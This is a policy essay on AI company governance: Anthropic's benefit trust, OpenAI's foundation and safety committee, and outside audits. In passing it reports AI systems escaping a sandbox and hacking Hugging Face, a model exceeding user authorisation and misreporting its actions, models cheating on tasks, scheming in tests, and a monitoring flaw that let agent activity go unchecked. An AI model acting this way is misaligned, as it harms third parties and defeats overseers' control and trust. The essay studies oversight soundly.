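The trust has been slow to use its power to appoint directors. Under Anthropic's certificate, the trust would gain the power to choose most of the directors on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024. If the board made the determination promptly, the trust could have chosen a majority by the summer of 2025.

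The trust's appointees did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until the spring of 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment in February, the trust had chosen three of the board's six members, if loops is right that it chose Liddell. Anthropic announced in April that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, which gave it four of seven seats. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's directors were therefore a majority for only a few weeks before the company filed to go public. For the next five months they held three of six seats, and a founder was entitled to break ties.

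The vacancy may have innocent explanations. A company worth around a trillion dollars needs experienced directors, and many of the people who understand AI have investments or jobs that conflict with the role. Loops presumes that Kreps left because of such a conflict. But the trust could have prepared by keeping a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve. If it needs half a year to fill a seat, its majority is of little use in an emergency.

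The trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. Two of the five were open until 21 October 2026, when Anthropic named Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as a trustee (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He joined Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

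That seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. When he became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah praising his background in law, governance and international affairs. In August 2026, he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The appointment came during continuing tension between the company and the Trump administration (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

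Cuéllar gave up his seat on the trust, so he is not overseeing his own colleagues, and he may bring the trustees' concerns into daily decisions. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But the rule against financial interests is meant to prevent doubts about trustees' independence, and it is much less effective if a trustee can move directly to a senior post at the company. The same problem arose with OpenAI's well-being council, but it matters more at Anthropic because trustees help decide who can dismiss the chief executive. A waiting period would largely solve it here too.

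The trust's visible influence consists mostly of these appointments. They have given Anthropic a board with extensive experience of large organisations. Narasimhan, for instance, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and the company cited his work in a heavily regulated industry as a reason to want him. The trust's influence on particular decisions is much harder to judge. The trustees advise Anthropic in private, so outsiders can't tell whether management would have done the same without them. No publicly known dispute has forced the trustees to choose between accepting a decision and changing the board.

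### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, predates the listing. It argues that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company had not published the trust's terms, and shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust.

Anthropic disclosed part of the basis for this worry in 2023, when it explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. But it did not give the percentages, which determine how easily shareholders could overrule the trustees. If abolishing the trust took 60% of the shares, a few large investors and the founders might manage it quickly, whereas a 95% requirement would make it almost impossible.

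The company had a reasonable case for including an override. It described the trust as an experiment, which could go wrong. Trustees who choose their own successors might become careless or use their power for a cause unrelated to AI safety, and no electorate could vote them out. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article also says that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees therefore have some supervision, but it comes from the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, and the public has no equivalent right.

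None of this justifies keeping the terms secret. On 7 October 2026, loops noted that the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. The company's certificate contained no way to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that an opaque trust had enormous influence over the company.

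Some critics thought the trust was too weak, while others thought it was too strong. Both groups were partly guessing, because they couldn't see all of its rules.

The prospectus confirmed the trust's four seats, described the check on one of them, and explained how trustees take office and how long they serve. It also showed that the founders now have more than half of the general vote, so outside investors cannot outvote them. If an override of the trust counts those votes, Amazon and Google could not use it without the founders' help, which makes one of the original fears less likely to come true.

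The founders are now the greater concern. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This is a fair description of the designated seat, provided the nominating committee goes along with them. The trust's other three seats are safer because, as Stokel-Walker reported, several parties would have to agree to change the whole structure. But the founders can win a vote on a release without abolishing the trust if just one of its four directors sides with them.

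In its filing, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the Class F share, investors impatient for profit could gradually win the three seats that the trust does not control. The share protects well against that, but it does not address the danger that the founders, who run the company and have staked their careers on it, might themselves release something they shouldn't. Only the trust's directors can stop them, so the trust's independence from the founders matters.

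The founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only Shah still serves from the original five, so the founders' direct influence has faded. But a group that elects its own members tends to elect similar people. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone. This gives Daniela Amodei a chance to object before the trustees commit to a candidate, though not a veto.

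Anthropic presented Bernanke's appointment in July as an addition to an independent body that holds the company to its mission. He is hard to portray as someone who needs the company's approval. Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with incomplete information. But in the cyberattack case, the trustees would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and they would depend on the company's staff or outside testers to explain the test results. The vacant seat is an obvious place for someone who could interpret those results without help.

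Anthropic could also fix the timing problem without giving the trust a veto. It could notify the trustees before every release above a set level of risk, and let a majority of them pause the release once, for perhaps two weeks, while they talk to the directors or replace one. This would give the trustees time to use the powers they already hold.

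## What did OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee do when tested?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors have fought publicly with management. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats when he returned. OpenAI has since given a safety committee the narrower power to halt a model's release, and the committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice.

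### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors could not elect or remove the directors, and a cap limited the earliest investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

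These directors had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because they could dismiss the chief executive themselves. But they had no power over the people and companies the business depended on. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and held a licence to its technology. Employees owned stakes in the company's future profits and were about to sell some of those stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

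The board had also shrunk to six members, because three directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced. The six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dismissing the chief executive now took four votes instead of the five needed with nine directors.

### Five days in November 2023

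On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of this only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

On Saturday, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or with the company's safety practices.

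On Sunday, Altman went to the office to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

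Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached a deal that gave Altman his job back four days after he lost it. The deal followed what Stokel-Walker calls "an unprecedented employee revolt". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

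The directors gave way because the nonprofit might otherwise have ended up controlling a company with hardly any staff, not because a court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal. Employees who threaten to leave usually have to find new jobs one by one, but Microsoft could hire nearly all of OpenAI's at once, and it already had a licence to the technology they had built. The board's legal power gave it little leverage over a partner that could rebuild the company elsewhere.

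The directors also made mistakes that a better-prepared board could avoid. They hadn't lined up a permanent successor, warned Microsoft in good time or explained what Altman had done. An explanation backed by documents might have won over some employees, but probably not most, because they still stood to lose a lot of money if the share sale fell through.

Dismissing a chief executive is also about the most disruptive thing a board can do. If the directors had instead delayed one model for a month, everyone would have kept their jobs and stakes, and few would have had reason to revolt. The events of November 2023 are therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if a board only tried to stop a release.

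### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

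OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind them. Toner gave a different account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied by citing WilmerHale's conclusion.

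The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from management, so if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, they can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. WilmerHale may well be right that no safety dispute caused the dismissal, but the loss of trust could still have mattered for safety.

### What the attorneys general obtained

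In May 2024, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases and has the authority to delay one until its concerns are resolved. Altman was a member at first, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

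OpenAI was also planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

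OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation got about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the power to appoint and remove directors, and not through its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells major assets or gives other shareholders a vote on directors. Both states' agreements describe the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Other shareholders might therefore also be able to remove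 a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a rival was about to launch would break this rule, but the same vote could be legal at most public benefit corporations.

How much this matters depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". Suppose management wants to cut the testing period from six weeks to two to launch before a rival. A director could treat this as a scheduling decision and consider the revenue lost by waiting, or treat it as a safety decision and ignore that revenue. OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

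The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation. It can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds, so management cannot weaken the committee by loosening those thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. OpenAI must show this contract to California's attorney general but does not have to make it public.

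These conditions are easier for the public to enforce than the terms of Anthropic's trust, because the California agreement allows disputes to go to court and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's consent. But the attorneys general have less power over changes to the structure than over breaches of it. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up control of the company, and "advance notice" before materially changing the committee's authority. Neither clause requires the attorney general's approval, so a state that objected would have to go to court quickly.

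In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable mission. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

### How a model gets released

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 sets out the steps the company would take to release the model that helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

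| Step | What happens | Who outside management can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff measure the model's abilities and safeguards | Outside testers, if OpenAI invites them |
| Safety Advisory Group | Internal leaders recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | Independent experts, if the group asks for their opinion |
| Chief executive | Altman, or someone he designates, decides | Nobody |
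| Safety and Security Committee | Directors review the decision and can halt the release | The committee's members |
| After release | Customers use the model | The attorneys general, if OpenAI has broken its agreements |

Management controls the first three steps. It appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final word within the group. The chief executive can decide without hearing from them, because the framework denies the group any ability to "filibuster".

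The group also depends on the staff who test the models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outside testers can improve the information that reaches the committee. In November 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and check whether models try to subvert the company's controls. The testers may publicly explain the limits on their access, but they cannot stop a release.

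The committee is therefore the first point at which anyone outside management can say no to a launch. The framework, which predates the restructuring, describes the committee's role loosely. It gives the committee "visibility" into the process and lets it review decisions, which the board can reverse, so a launch could go ahead before the committee had looked at it. The right of approval in the California agreement is stronger. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also describes the committee as having the final say on new models.

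### What the committee has done

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that the committee had many other times delayed a release by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

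This is a better record than most outside bodies at AI companies have. It also suggests that the committee does review models before their release. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay could have been a week to finish some paperwork or two months to fix a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

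The hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was a harder test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

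OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but decided they did not need to stop the tests. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

The committee's power to halt releases did not help, because the models attacked another company before they were released. Its remit also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its members could have asked for the tests to stop if they had known about the earlier warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they knew. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but as of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

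The committee may lack the time and staff to find such things out. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so this doesn't prove he sees no role for the foundation in oversight. Even two full-time analysts who could attend safety meetings and read incident reports would make a warning much less likely to stay inside a product team. If the foundation asks, the company must provide reasonable staff and resources for free, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

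The committee also needs employees who are willing to talk to it. The fear described by the three fired safety researchers in their October letter would therefore weaken the committee too.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Until September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. The foundation could remove the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly have been removing themselves.

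A sensible argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board routinely see its plans and budgets, while a separate foundation board might know only what management chose to send it. The old board's trouble in 2023 was partly a lack of information. But the same directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

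The foundation has its own financial stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026. Anthropic's trust has no such stake in Anthropic. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose almost $20 billion on paper, about 20 times the minimum it planned to spend in the following year. In safety decisions, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests, including the foundation's, but such a delay would still mean giving up money that could pay for medical research.

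Kolter's separate seat is a good compromise. He has no duty to the commercial company or responsibility for its profits, but he can attend its board and committee meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. He can't outvote a committee alone, however, and the attorneys general required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the foundation's board.

In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI gave that second seat to Paul Christiano. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also sits on the safety committee and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

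In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these were subjective estimates. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

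Christiano has made a career in AI safety, which no member of Anthropic's trust had done as of October 2026. He can read a test report and notice which test is missing. He has also said publicly what he is worried about, so if he resigned over a release, people would pay attention. But most foundation directors still sit on both boards, and he has one vote. A sceptic could add that OpenAI gains credibility from his name whether or not it follows his advice. His own standard is the right way to answer that objection, but outsiders can apply it only if OpenAI publishes more about the committee's work.

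### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

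Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported accurately on what it had done. These faults are worse in combination. A user can respond when an assistant admits that it opened someone's email without permission, but may not find out if the assistant misreports what it did.

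The decision hurt OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also doubts that it was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

None of these reports describes the Safety and Security Committee as taking part in the decision. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". The simplest explanation is that management dropped the model before the committee had to rule on it, since the chief executive can reject a release without asking anyone. But the committee might have asked for more test results, or let management know that it would refuse. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee's questions had delayed models before. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher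 at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

If the committee stopped the model, outside directors overruled management at a high commercial cost, and nobody revolted. If management stopped it, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI's managers were careful that month, but little evidence of what the committee would do if management were less careful.

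The release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, may be a better test of the committee, because management wanted to go ahead. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, making it the company's first model to reach that level. The 2025 framework had no safeguard standards for such models and required OpenAI to halt their development until it had written some. The company had paused its largest planned training run in August while it prepared a new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and was improvising the safeguards.

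OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than the company's earlier models. The safety committee may have had good reasons to approve the release, such as strong monitoring of how customers used the model, but it has not published them.

OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to describe when and how the safety committee has used its powers. OpenAI could do this without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers. For each major model, it could publish when the committee received the test results, any changes it required, and its decision. For GPT-6.1 Astra, disclosing whether the model was ever brought to the committee would be enough.

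## What does external review of models and safety practices add?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees get most of their information about a model from the company's own staff. External review gives them, and sometimes the public, a second source. Reviewers may test a model, check the company's written case that it is safe, or examine the company's daily practices. Each shows something different, though people loosely call all three "audits".

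| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk report | Auditing practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | Does the company do what it says, and does it work? |
| Main evidence | The model | The report and the documents behind it | Internal systems, records and staff |
| Usual blind spot | How the company uses the model internally | Risks the company left out of its report | Anything outside the agreed scope or dates |

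Many of the best-documented examples come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR has done all three kinds of work, and it usually publishes the terms on which the company gave it access.

### Testing a model

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically assess what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can help with both. For the model that helps with cyberattacks, a tester might first measure how often it breaks into a practice network with its safeguards removed, and then test the safeguards.

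A large developer may invite many testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine for one company. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities as well as safeguards. Smaller organisations tested narrower subjects, such as deception. Testers could publish their own results, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

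METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of such work. OpenAI gave METR (2026) online access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. METR focused more on what the model could do than on whether it was trustworthy. METR thinks limited ability currently does more than good behaviour to keep models from causing a catastrophic loss of control.

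METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates its "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating.

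| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An outside test is less independent than it looks if the tester needs the company's figures to reach a conclusion.

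OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve what METR published. Both sides understood informally that this was a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

That is still more than METR had in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, in which METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

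A tester can avoid these restrictions by working without the company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen in which the developers had no involvement. Some researchers reserve the term "third-party" for such work. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes evaluation under contract as "second-party", and argues that truly independent testers bring a wider range of expertise and can respond faster. But independent testers usually have to wait until the model is public, and they can't remove its safeguards or read its raw reasoning unless the developer has released the model's files. A government institute is in a better position than either kind of tester because it doesn't need a company's money or goodwill to survive, but it too needs permission to test an unreleased model unless the law provides otherwise.

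### Reviewing a company's risk report

A risk report sets out a company's argument that the danger from its models is acceptably low. An outside reviewer checks that argument much as a referee checks a scientific paper.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still given the most reassuring answer.

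The survey form also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule a higher level of risk in or out. Five people at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed it did meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the original version of the same review, lists this as a significant issue. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

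METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough to automate a risky field of science, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. Recording this disagreement about the reasons is useful because if Anthropic used the same survey for a much stronger model, the conclusion might be wrong, and there would be no months of public use to check it against.

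The review took about nine weeks. Anthropic shared supporting documents on 6 March, METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and both versions came out on 8 May. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto publication, but did neither. The model was already on sale, so the review could not affect its release, though it could improve Anthropic's next report.

Reviewers with access to private material can tell readers whether a company's redactions leave out anything important. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought the company could have published part of one.

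Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. One answer concerned a scan of training tasks for any that might reward the model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR.

METR's larger doubt was whether the model had behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but thought several steps in the argument were weak.

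When METR and an internal team reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, the company largely agreed with their criticism but published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The decision to publish seems right, because readers got the reviews with the report and could judge the disagreements themselves.

### Auditing what a company does

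A company can have a sound risk report and a well-tested model and still fail to notice what its own AI agents are doing. Outside reviewers can check for this failure only if they can see the company's internal systems.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to notice without knowing how Anthropic's infrastructure worked, so a tester with access only to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

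METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could but could not yet make one very hard to stop, though it expected that to change within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, so the general worry was sound, but engineers can't use an industry-wide assessment to decide which upcoming tests to cancel.

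The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could leave silently at any point before approving the release of their private information, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR told it in private and left without readers ever knowing. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement about which redactions to contest.

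After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The dates they were asked to examine mattered even more. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period began the day the company resumed its tests after the server crash, so it left out both earlier warnings, when people could most easily have prevented the attack. The resulting 91-page analysis details how the agents cooperated, but for judging OpenAI's safety practices, it is at least as important to know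 why managers let the tests continue.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance developed by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage leads. The scheme covers the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. By level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

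The institute recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A hospital that hears a company has "passed an audit" should ask which level it was, because a level 1 audit could miss a problem that managers had deliberately hidden. Only the higher levels would give much protection against that.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to host outside evaluators permanently, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refused a request for information would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and take serious unresolved problems to the directors or to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust.

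This last step would bring external reviewers' findings to the people who can act on them. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 could have told the safety committee about the first suspicious activity. Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman has promised outsiders similar access at OpenAI.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Some problems are easy to fix once somebody finds them. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards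 against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes.

Cases in which outsiders changed a release are harder to find. The closest may be Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version with further training. But the company had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it would probably have retrained the model without Apollo's advice. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, at far greater cost, after its own evaluations.

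*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for a pattern across 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were about a particular model or developer and might be a safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own policies. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

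For each of the 179 findings, the authors searched for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response in 154 cases (86%) and found one in the other 25.

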